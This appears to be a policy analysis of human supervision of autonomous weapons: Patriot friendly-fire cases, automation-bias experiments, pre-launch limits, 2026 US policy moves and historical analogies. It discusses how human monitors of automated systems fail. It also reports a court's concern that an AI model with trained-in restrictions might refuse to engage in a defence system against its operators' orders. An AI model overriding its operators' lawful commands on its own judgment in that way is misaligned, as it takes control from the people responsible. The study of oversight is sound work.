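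After the shootdowns, Maj. Gen. Michael Vane asked how to establish vigilance at the right moment in a job that was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it fails, and that an inadequately trained crew turns a supervised weapon into a fully automatic one in practice. In his experience, officials accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting the requirement for human control.

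The Air Force's remedy was to bar Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval, so the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

The Army later added checks to the decision to fire and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests that departed from the script. The problem extends beyond the Patriot. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea that had been mistaken for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both pilots ejected safely.

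### What experiments have measured

Accidents show that supervisors can fail but not how often they succeed. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people follow a machine's advice, using about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly or fully obscured aircraft as belonging to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds, a human analyst or an algorithm then suggested an answer, right or wrong at random, and the participant could switch to it. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

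Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random and there were only two options, it contradicted their first answer about half the time. If they rarely abandoned an answer the adviser agreed with, they switched in a little under half of the disagreements.

Among people advised by the algorithm, those who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching. The chance was 25% for people with moderate knowledge and experience, and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Making the task harder increased switching by three to four percentage points, about twice as much as describing the algorithm as extensively tested. A short course that familiarises operators with AI might therefore make them trust it more without helping them judge when they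 should, although the survey compared different people rather than following anyone through training.

Switching was not always an error, because half of the advice was right. The survey probably understates automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, because it differs from supervision in two ways. Participants formed their own view before they saw the advice, but a supervisor often sees the machine's label first. Participants also kept their own answer if they did nothing, while a supervisor who does nothing lets the machine's choice stand.

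In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgment, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Their training in military technology and decision-making may explain this, but the academy also selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The researchers say they cannot prove that training was the cause. The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, so the result is weak evidence of how the same person would do in the eleventh hour of a quiet watch.

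In two newer experiments, participants saw the AI's judgment on screen as they made their own decisions. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), participants wore virtual-reality headsets and saw a landscape as if from a quadcopter. Each eight-minute block contained 50 objects, 20 of them targets, which allowed a little under ten seconds per object. A marker around each object turned red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not, and participants pressed a button to give their own answer.

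*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) used a similar task with a deliberately degraded view and varied the AI's speed and accuracy. In one condition, the label appeared instantly and was right 78% of the time. The researchers wanted to compare the reflexive agreement an instant label can produce with the conflict people face when a later label contradicts what they have already seen. If a delay does make people more critical, designers could withhold the machine's label for a second or two. An attacking drone usually has time for this delay, but a ship's missile defence often does not.

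In all four experiments, participants had to classify every object. None reproduced General Vane's problem, in which a person watches a system work correctly for hours and must then recognise the one shot he should stop.

### How missed mistakes add up

The share of mistakes a supervisor catches matters more as the number of attacks grows. In the hypothetical cases below, the software proposes targets, some of which are wrong.

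| Case | Wrong targets proposed | Share the supervisor catches | Wrong targets he misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 proposals, attentive supervisor | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 1,000 proposals, inattentive supervisor | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| 5,000 proposals, inattentive supervisor | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| 1,000 proposals, better software, inattentive supervisor | 5 | 30% | 3.5 |

Even an inattentive supervisor prevents some mistaken attacks. But if automation lets a force attack five times as many targets and leaves less time to review each one, the supervisor could miss 70 mistakes instead of 4, even if the software is equally accurate.

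Better software can also make people less attentive. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In the table, the better software is still worth having because it avoids more mistakes than the supervisor's inattention lets through. It would not be worth having if it only reduced wrong targets from 20 to 10, since the supervisor would then miss 7 of the 10.

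Even a good supervisor can be mistaken in most of his objections. Suppose the attentive supervisor also objects to 2% of the 980 correct targets. He then stops about 20 correct attacks along with 16 wrong ones. A commander who sees only this record may press him to object less often, particularly in a war that is going badly.

### Whether oversight collapses

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, claimed in April 2026 that human-on-the-loop oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions". It argued that automation bias, short decision windows and machine speed lead supervisors to approve the system's decisions without real scrutiny. ARI drew on earlier research and accidents and offered no new data.

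The Patriot record only partly supports the claim. ARI presents the F/A-18 shootdown as a person ratifying a machine's decision, but the officer had not approved an engagement. He misunderstood, or forgot, what his order would do in automatic mode. A display warning him that the launcher would fire might have helped him more than a few extra seconds. ARI also says that the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds, but the report it cites, by Hawley, does not contain that figure.

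Other evidence also points away from a general collapse. The crew of the Vincennes rejected the machine's output. By the rough estimate above, participants in the nine-country experiment kept their own answer in more than half of the disagreements, and the cadets showed better judgment than comparable civilians. But none of these people was supervising a weapon that fires by default, so the experiments do not refute ARI either.

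Hawley is nearly as pessimistic, calling reliable supervision of a complex automated system an unreasonable expectation. But he supports near-autonomous defence against a saturation attack, where a supervisor who interferes too much could lose the battle, and he sets conditions for using such systems prudently. Crews must accept that the system can be wrong and learn when to trust it. They need long training on difficult cases rather than rote drills, and engineers must be able to redesign the system after watching people use it. Air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier deck crews stay alert in complex, unpredictable work, so the standard is achievable, although Hawley thought Patriot units did not meet it.

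Oversight probably does collapse when one person has a few seconds per target, sees only what the machine shows him, and has never seen it fail. But ARI's claim is too broad, because it doesn't fit an operator who is watching two drones over open country and can make them circle while he looks.

ARI proposes a law that would give a person at least 5 seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defence would be exempt. ARI says people need about 3 seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation and gain little more after about 7. One of its two sources for this is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, whose task differs from that of drone operators. A bigger problem is that ARI also says an operator with 10 seconds or less cannot process and override a recommendation. If that is true, the 5-second minimum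 is too short. ARI calls the minimum a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee of it, and also wants better training and displays.

Kahn and colleagues doubt one of the best-known reports of rubber-stamping, that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge each person the Lavender system proposed as a target in Gaza. They think the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made the most important decision before operators reviewed any names.

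### Limits fixed before launch

If people can't judge well in the last seconds before a strike, they can make decisions earlier. A 2025 paper in *Ethics and Information Technology* argues that people can exercise control by setting limits on area, duration, target type and circumstances before launch. An order might allow a drone to attack one air-defence launcher inside a five-square-kilometre block of forest during the next half hour, and only if it detects no other vehicle within 100 metres. If time ran out, the drone would fly to an empty field and disarm itself.

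The philosophical case for this position is that the machine never really decides to kill. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller, a professor of international law, argues that autonomous weapons execute targeting rules that people gave them before activation, so the people who set those rules made the decision to kill. He would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". He also thinks critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who perceives accurately and stays calm, when real soldiers in combat are often biased, frightened or exhausted.

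His argument is more useful for deciding who is responsible than for preventing mistakes. A person who tells a drone to attack anything that looks like a tank has made a decision, but it may be a very bad one. Preventing such mistakes depends on how narrow the limits are.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that civilian vehicles the software could mistake for a launcher enter each square kilometre at a rate of 0.3 an hour. A drone that searches 20 square kilometres for two hours will encounter about 12. If 2% of encounters lead to a wrong attack, 100 such missions produce up to 24 wrong attacks. Limiting each mission to five square kilometres and half an hour reduces encounters to 0.75 per mission and wrong attacks to 1.5 per 100 missions, one-sixteenth as many. To do as well on the longer missions, a supervisor would have to catch about 94% of the mistakes and would need a working link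 on every mission.

Tight limits also make the drone more likely to fail to find its target. A launcher driving at 30 km/h can be anywhere within one kilometre of where a scout saw it two minutes ago, an area of about 3 square kilometres. After ten minutes it can be up to five kilometres away, and the area is about 79 square kilometres. An army that launches soon after a sighting can accept much narrower limits than one that takes ten minutes to respond.

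The Patriot's history is some of the best evidence for this position. According to Hawley, its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing else flew there, and in a nuclear war the risk of a mistake seemed acceptable. The automatic mode was much less suitable for the crowded lower sky, where friendly aircraft were returning from missions. The choice of where to use it contributed as much to the shootdowns as anything the crews did in the last few seconds.

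### Changes after launch and unfamiliar scenes

Commanders set limits based on what they know at launch. During the flight, the enemy crew may surrender, a truce may begin, or friendly troops may advance into the area. If the chance of such a change is 1% in any ten minutes, it is about 11% over a two-hour mission.

Supporters can reply that short missions keep this risk low and that armies have always fired shells they could not recall. They can also propose programming the drone to break off if it detects something unexpected. But software that recognises a launcher may not recognise a white flag tied to it. If soldiers surrender a minute before the drone arrives, an expiry time will not protect them, and only a person with a link to the drone could call off the attack.

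*Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025) combines human intervention with limits set before launch. Bell, a US Army colonel, counts the ability to intervene as part of meaningful human control and wants stricter controls as a weapon's autonomy increases. When a weapon cannot communicate, he would permit only limited autonomous responses under strict conditions programmed in advance.

Software can also fail in places unlike those in its training data. The Pentagon's Maven system uses AI to find objects of interest in drone and satellite images. Engineers first trained it on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and according to ARI it was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion. Engineers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to its training data. ARI warns that a targeting program in an unfamiliar place can give wrong answers with high confidence,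 so that neither the software nor the operator detects the error.

This objection applies to some limits more than others. A clock can end a mission after half an hour, and navigation software can keep a drone inside a boundary, even if the camera mistakes tractors for tanks. But limits on target type and rules against attacking near other vehicles work only if the drone recognises objects correctly. In an unfamiliar place, or against an enemy who uses decoys, these limits can fail along with the software they are meant to restrain. Limits on area, time and the number of attacks are therefore more dependable, as long as the enemy cannot mislead the drone about its location.

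Testing can reduce the remaining risk. Before the Pentagon awards a contract, ARI wants suppliers to document what data a system learned from, where it fails, and where nobody should use it. A commander with that document could refuse to send a drone trained on desert images into a snowy town. Heller expects that better sensors and AI will eventually let autonomous weapons comply with the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do. He may be right, but his forecast doesn't justify trusting a particular drone where nobody has tested it.

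Approval before launch can also become a formality. An officer who approves 200 missions in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each, far more than the 4.8 seconds in the ship example, but that may not be enough to check who lives in each area. The 2003 standby order was also a restriction commanders set in advance, and it failed because the officer who lifted it did not realise what would follow.

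### What limits would preserve under competition

An army that relies on limits set before launch keeps most of the advantages of removing the supervisor, since its drones can still attack when out of contact. An adversary without limits gains only the attacks that the limits rule out, such as long searches over wide areas or strikes on doubtful targets. In the earlier game, limits raise S, the value to a state of showing restraint alone, so it has less reason to abandon restraint when its rival does.

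If limits were set before launch, an identifiable person would still make a decision, with time to study the place and the likely targets. The limits would also protect civilians outside the permitted area, whether or not the software works. But they would not preserve anyone's chance to notice a mistake while the weapon is in flight.

Wartime pressure can erode limits too. Bell gives the example of the "cruiser rules", which required warships to ensure the crew's safety before sinking a merchant ship. Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning in 1915, because its submarines were vulnerable on the surface and a British blockade was hurting it. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 reaffirmed the rules. The United States had supported them but used unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan in the Second World War. Bell concludes that states under pressure may abandon established norms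 and that vague principles cannot govern a new weapon.

A limit of five square kilometres is less vague than "appropriate levels of human judgment", but a planner can change it to 50 with a simple edit, which is quicker and less conspicuous than taking supervisors away from their consoles. An army that wanted to keep its limits in place when the fighting was going badly would have to set maximums that planners cannot change, and require anyone who exceeds them to record the reason.

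It could also keep supervisors wherever a link exists. Suppose they are in contact on 30% of the missions in the forest example and catch 80% of the mistakes on those missions. Per 100 missions, they would prevent about 6 of the 24 wrong attacks under the wide limits and fewer than one under the narrow limits. Supervisors are therefore most valuable on long searches over wide areas, where they are also more likely to lose contact.

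## Whether competition has already weakened the rules on supervision

A government can easily rewrite its rules on supervision if they are policy and not law. In 2026 the Trump administration changed much of what surrounds Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, but no new version of the directive itself was public by early December. Officials cited adversaries as a reason for some of the changes, but they also cited cost, slow bureaucracy and a quarrel with one company, so it is hard to tell how much competition contributed.

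### Contracts for "any lawful use"

On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders an AI strategy that opens with the American policy of keeping global "dominance" in AI (Department of War, 2026). He also told the department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

A company that sells an AI model to the military can limit its use in the contract. Without such limits, only the law and the department's own policies restrict how the military uses the model. The law of armed conflict has no general rule requiring a supervisor, and the directive is a policy that the Pentagon could relax. If it did, a contract that ruled out unsupervised weapons would still forbid using the model in them, but a contract that allowed any lawful use would not.

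The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Taken literally, that power could cover parts of Directive 3000.09. There is no public sign that the board has used it on the directive. The Pentagon would have to tell Congress if it waived the directive.

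Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that speed "defines victory in the AI era" and that the department would match the pace of America's AI industry. He was comparing the department with American companies, not with China or Russia. His view matters more than most because he is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

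### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security and to bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

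Hegseth relied on two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She called the administrative record behind the government's actions "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). According to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down one designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

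Anthropic challenged the other designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April three judges declined to suspend it while the case continued. In their order, which appears in Reason's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), they said Anthropic's refusal over surveillance and "lethal autonomous warfare" had prompted the designation. They were reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and defence contract work, while Lin's ruling still blocked the broader measures. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full appeals court to review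 the decision.

The appeals court was mainly concerned with who controls the software, and it did not decide whether the United States may use weapons that nobody supervises. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into the model, so the department reasonably worried that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". If Claude helped to run a ship's missile defence and refused to act because it mistook the situation for a forbidden one, the ship could be lost even though no officer had decided to hold fire. This worry is serious, but it is strongest for defences that the directive already lets fire by themselves under supervision, and much weaker for loitering munitions.

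Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

Officials mostly defended the designation as a matter of who has command. Michael celebrated that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Both men were arguing over who sets the limits, so someone could agree with them and still want Congress or the Pentagon to require a human supervisor.

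The dispute has probably had little direct effect on drones, because Claude is a large language model that analysts and planners use, while the attack drones in Ukraine run small vision programs on cheap computers. The effect on other suppliers may be larger. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, so a company that wants Pentagon contracts now has a strong reason not to insist on limits of its own.

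### The April targeting doctrine

In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. The document is not classified, but the Pentagon did not publish it. Bloomberg News saw a copy, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns that American forces may even need "completely autonomous systems" because future wars will be fast and adversaries are making progress with AI.

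The first of these phrases seems to describe a human on the loop, but it does not specify whether the person can stop the action. A "completely autonomous" system presumably has nobody who can stop it. The doctrine presents such systems as a possible need, not a plan, and it does not authorise any weapon. Such a drone would still have to pass the directive's senior review. But doctrine affects how staffs train and what they practise in exercises, so it can change what officers regard as normal before anyone changes the approval rules.

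The new edition also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It says the technology poses "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war. The new edition also has more on preventing civilian harm than the previous one. The Pentagon had recently announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran.

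A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises, wargames and forecasts. If so, officers may have written much of the new chapter before the dispute with Anthropic began. The previous update was in September 2024, under President Biden.

### What officials say about the human role, and what auditors found

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The statement doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the new chapter is about the future. But someone still has to decide which operational decisions are critical. The claim about selecting targets is also hard to reconcile with a ship's automatic missile defence, which selects targets autonomously, unless the official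 was not counting older software as AI.

The pace of operations also affects how much a person in the loop can do. NOTUS reported that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams work in parallel, so reviewers may have had far longer for each target, but a force can keep its formal rule while giving each reviewer less time. In the same war, American forces hit a girls' school by mistake, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. A reviewer who saw only that label would have had no reason to object.

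KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a 14 October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The GAO surveyed ten officials who were building ten AI weapons and tools. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines for responsible AI, which encourage real-time monitoring. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

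The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, so the GAO's sample of ten can't represent them well. Even if the GAO had picked the ten at random, the share of officials who don't know about monitoring could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Some of the ten were also at an early stage. The staffing figures are easier to interpret. In 2023 the office that helps teach these guidelines received permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of those posts, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The guidelines can therefore lose much of their effect without anyone repealing them.

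### NSPM-11 and the overdue directive

On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), his order on AI in national security. He wrote that competitors had been using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but he named no country or weapon. The memorandum comes closer than any other American policy document of 2026 to the old argument that adversaries will not supervise their weapons.

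But Trump did not conclude that the United States should supervise less. He ordered agencies to make sure that AI systems are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". He defined controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". An operator who can call off a drone's dive clearly has that ability. An officer who grounds the remaining drones after one hits the wrong truck may have it too, because corrective action can come after the harm. A new directive could require that operators be able to stop a strike, or only that they be able to respond afterward.

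The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required him to review it every year after that. It cites the rapid development of AI and respect for the chain of command as reasons for the update, not the conduct of adversaries. No updated text was public by 2 December, 90 days after the deadline. Hegseth may have missed the deadline, or he may have issued an update without publishing it, as the Pentagon did with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so outsiders may never see some of the rules. Nobody outside the government can yet say whether any new directive loosens supervision, and the 2023 version remains the best public guide to American policy.

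Trump immediately rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, Biden's 2024 order on AI, along with its associated guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to take the human out of the loop in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rescinding it is weak evidence that anyone wants to automate a nuclear launch, but it removes one obstacle to doing so.

Politicians expected different things from the rewrite. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy would be outdated within six months and had to take account of "what the adversaries are doing". Gallego, who was more worried about the consequences at home, told NOTUS that taking people out of the kill chain makes it easier to kill, and therefore easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He may be right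 about officers who have to fight alongside these weapons, but the people who set delivery deadlines face different incentives.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new four-star headquarters to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed services. Despite its name, much of its work would concern drones in general, including piloted ones. Hegseth wanted quantity as well as quality, and said in his speech that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread "low-cost, high-precision strike", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

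Hegseth also drew lessons from Ukraine about production and learning. Voice of America's *Глава Пентагону оголосив про створення командування автономної війни* (2026) reports him saying that no single type of drone wins wars and that the Pentagon needed a system built to adapt. He named the planning effort Project Agincourt, after the battle in which an outnumbered English army with longbows beat French troops in armour. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) says that the command's approved mission, given in an internal memorandum of 30 November, includes "winning the cost exchange". This means that American forces should destroy expensive targets with cheap weapons and avoid using expensive weapons on cheap ones, which they can also do with piloted drones.

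The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. In October, the law firm Greenberg Traurig said it "remains a concept" (*Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, 2026). The Pentagon wants it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Each service will also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

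Accounts differ on how much the Pentagon needs from Congress. Greenberg Traurig says the president can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, though the command may need new legislation to get the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants. Vincent reports that a new command of this kind needs statutory authorisation. According to the November memorandum, Hegseth can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress does not act.

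No publicly known feature of the command loosens a rule on supervision. The command matters for the future because it would create a senior officer, a budget and military careers that depend on autonomous weapons.

### Congress and the allies

The Senate Armed Services Committee moved in the other direction on supervision. On 10 June it finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI but would also write limits on them into law. According to Liang, the bill would require systems to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or terminate. They would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of how they selected targets.

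The Senate text is stricter than the directive, which requires a supervisor only for weapons that use certain exemptions from senior review. A drone built without a radio, like the later versions of Russia's V2U, would seem to fail the Senate test. It is less clear whether a drone would pass if it has a radio but continues its attack when jamming cuts the link, because a person could supervise it only some of the time. The text also seems to require only that a person be able to supervise, not that anyone watch each attack.

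The bill would turn the Pentagon's existing review into a legal requirement and set up a database of failures and near misses. It would ban AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. If Congress imposed the new duty and accepted the cut, the testing might be superficial.

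Democrats wrote most of the language, and the committee's Republican majority put it into the draft. So the fear of adversaries has not persuaded both parties that they can do without supervision. In June the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor, and in the summer Liang thought it was uncertain whether Congress would pass its provisions on autonomous weapons. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more freedom, requiring it to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive. The Senate's rules have no legal force until both chambers agree on a text and the president signs it.

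The evidence that Britain has reconsidered its requirement for human involvement is very weak. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a mid-2026 item from the Russian regional news site 72news.ru, says in one sentence, citing the Financial Times, that Britain may allow AI to choose targets in war, but gives no details. "Choose" could mean that software proposes targets for an officer to approve, which is already common, or that a drone attacks whatever it selects.

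No well-documented change in another NATO member's rules is publicly known either, though governments can revise military doctrine without announcing it. Some partners outside NATO are already working with American attack drones. Voice of America reports that US Central Command has formed a multinational task force for them with Middle Eastern partners, and that Bahrain has joined. An attack by one of those drones on the wrong target in a partner's territory would be the first real test of Gallego's warning about host countries.

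### Whether adversaries caused the changes

Officials mentioned rivals in connection with nearly every change, but rarely because those rivals do not supervise their weapons.

| Change in 2026 | What officials said about adversaries | Other reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" contracts | The strategy opens with American "dominance" in AI | Speed, keeping up with American industry |
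| Designation of Anthropic | Not a main reason | Control of software during operations, the chain of command |
| April targeting doctrine | Their advances in AI may require completely autonomous systems | The speed of future war, lessons from exercises |
| NSPM-11 | They use AI with little regard for human oversight | Bureaucracy, dependence on single vendors |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Cheap drones would keep constant pressure on an enemy | Cost, mass production, lessons from Ukraine |

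When defence officials cite adversaries to justify a change, that is weak evidence that competition caused it, because they often cite adversaries for changes with other causes too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that competition drove a given change. If it did, officials would cite adversaries 95% of the time. If cost or politics drove the change, they would do so 70% of the time, because it helps to win support. Finding that they cited adversaries would then raise the chance only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%. Finding that they did not would be more informative, lowering the chance to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%.

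The memorandum's orders are better evidence of why it was issued than its words about rivals. NSPM-11 devotes one clause to competitors' lack of oversight, but it orders agencies to make sure that no company can disable or modify a military AI system without the government's approval, to obtain models from several vendors, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Taken alone, those orders suggest that Trump was responding to Anthropic. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum likewise stresses faster adoption and clear lines of accountability.

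The timing is also evidence against the simple explanation that adversaries caused the rule changes. Robert Work and Frank Kendall were warning about unsupervised enemy weapons by 2016, yet the Pentagon kept its general standard and its senior review in 2023. Several changes then came within a year under a new administration that disliked its predecessors' rules. But the evidence that Russia has dropped supervision dates mostly from late 2025 and 2026, so an official who waited for proof would also have acted at about this time, though none of the public documents cites that evidence.

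The April doctrine is the best evidence that competition has weakened the rules, because it explicitly links adversaries' progress to the possible need for completely autonomous systems. But the progress it cites is rivals' "advances in AI", which would put pressure on the United States whether or not those rivals supervised their weapons. Competition in general has clearly encouraged the Pentagon to automate faster, but there is little evidence that adversaries' lack of supervision in particular has led it to relax a rule. The most important rule is still, as far as outsiders can tell, the one from 2023.

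### Submarines and gas

The rules may still give way in a long war. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the American political scientist Jeffrey Legro asked why Britain and Germany abandoned some limits on warfare in the Second World War and kept others. Both countries abandoned limits on submarine warfare, but the main European belligerents largely refrained from using gas against each other. But Japan used gas in China, and Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its camps even though it did not use it against British troops.

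Germany had accepted the cruiser rules for submarines in 1936, and Hitler at first told his navy to follow them. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner Athenia without warning, apparently because the submarine's captain mistook the liner for an armed ship. The British concluded that unrestricted submarine warfare had begun. Britain was arming its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio. Germany treated such ships as taking part in the fighting and steadily widened the list of ships its submarines could sink on sight. By August 1940 it was attacking almost any ship in a large zone around Britain.

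A submarine that obeyed the rules was exposed to gunfire on the surface, and it had no room for a merchant crew. Britain also had little to threaten in return, because few German merchant ships were still at sea and Germany depended much less on imports by ship than Britain did.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war, but many states reserved the right to answer a gas attack in kind, and both sides in the Second World War kept large stocks. Gas was less useful to an army than the submarine was to the German navy, because soldiers had masks and a contaminated battlefield slowed the attacker too. Each side also feared gas attacks on its cities. Both sides held back even at dangerous moments. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship carrying mustard gas in the Italian port of Bari. The gas killed sailors and civilians, but neither side responded with a gas attack.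 In 1944 Churchill wanted his advisers to consider using gas against Germany, and they argued against it.

Legro tested several explanations for the difference. One is that states may hold back when breaking a limit would bring no military advantage. Another is that they may keep to rules that are clear, long-standing and widely accepted, but the submarine rules were clear and widely accepted and still failed. He put most weight on each armed service's culture, meaning its settled beliefs about how to win. German submariners had prepared for a war against trade and asked for freedom to fight it. The British navy thought of submarines mainly as weapons against warships and kept to the rules longer. Neither country's army had built its plans around gas, so few generals pressed for permission to use it.

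Military advantage probably deserves more credit than Legro gives it, since services tend to build their plans around weapons that work. But his account helps explain why Germany broke the rules early. Germany started the war with only 57 submarines, many of them too small for the Atlantic, so breaking the rules then gained it less than it would have later and risked angering the United States. A navy that had prepared for a different kind of war might have waited.

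Supervision of front-line attack drones looks more like the submarine rules. Under heavy jamming, a drone that waits for its operator loses targets, and the operator's radio can reveal his position, much as surfacing exposed a submarine. The limits are also unclear. Germany kept widening the class of ships it could sink on sight, and an army could likewise widen a "specific target group" from one tank formation to every vehicle in a valley. One confused incident can persuade the other side that restraint is over, as the sinking of the Athenia did. Compliance is even harder to see than it was at sea, where survivors could report that a submarine had given no warning. The threat to respond in kind is also weak, because an enemy who stops supervising his drones endangers civilians and his own troops but doesn't frighten a rival's leaders as much as gas attacks on their capital would have.

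There are two reasons to expect supervision to last longer than the submarine rules did. First, an army can let the operator choose the target and software finish the attack, which recovers much of the effectiveness lost to jamming. Submarine captains had no comparable compromise. Second, commanders have a self-interested reason to distrust a weapon that may attack their own troops, just as they had with gas that could blow back on them. Human control of nuclear launch is closer to the gas case, because retaliation could be catastrophic.

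If Legro is right, what armed forces train for in peacetime is a better guide than their governments' promises to whether they will keep supervision. The Autonomous Warfare Command therefore matters more than its modest legal status suggests. Its officers could come to see supervision as part of using these weapons competently, particularly if they practise with jammed links and study mistaken attacks. But if the command rewards them only for destroying targets cheaply, and nobody counts the targets destroyed by mistake, they will have reason to ask for looser rules even if every adversary supervises its own weapons.
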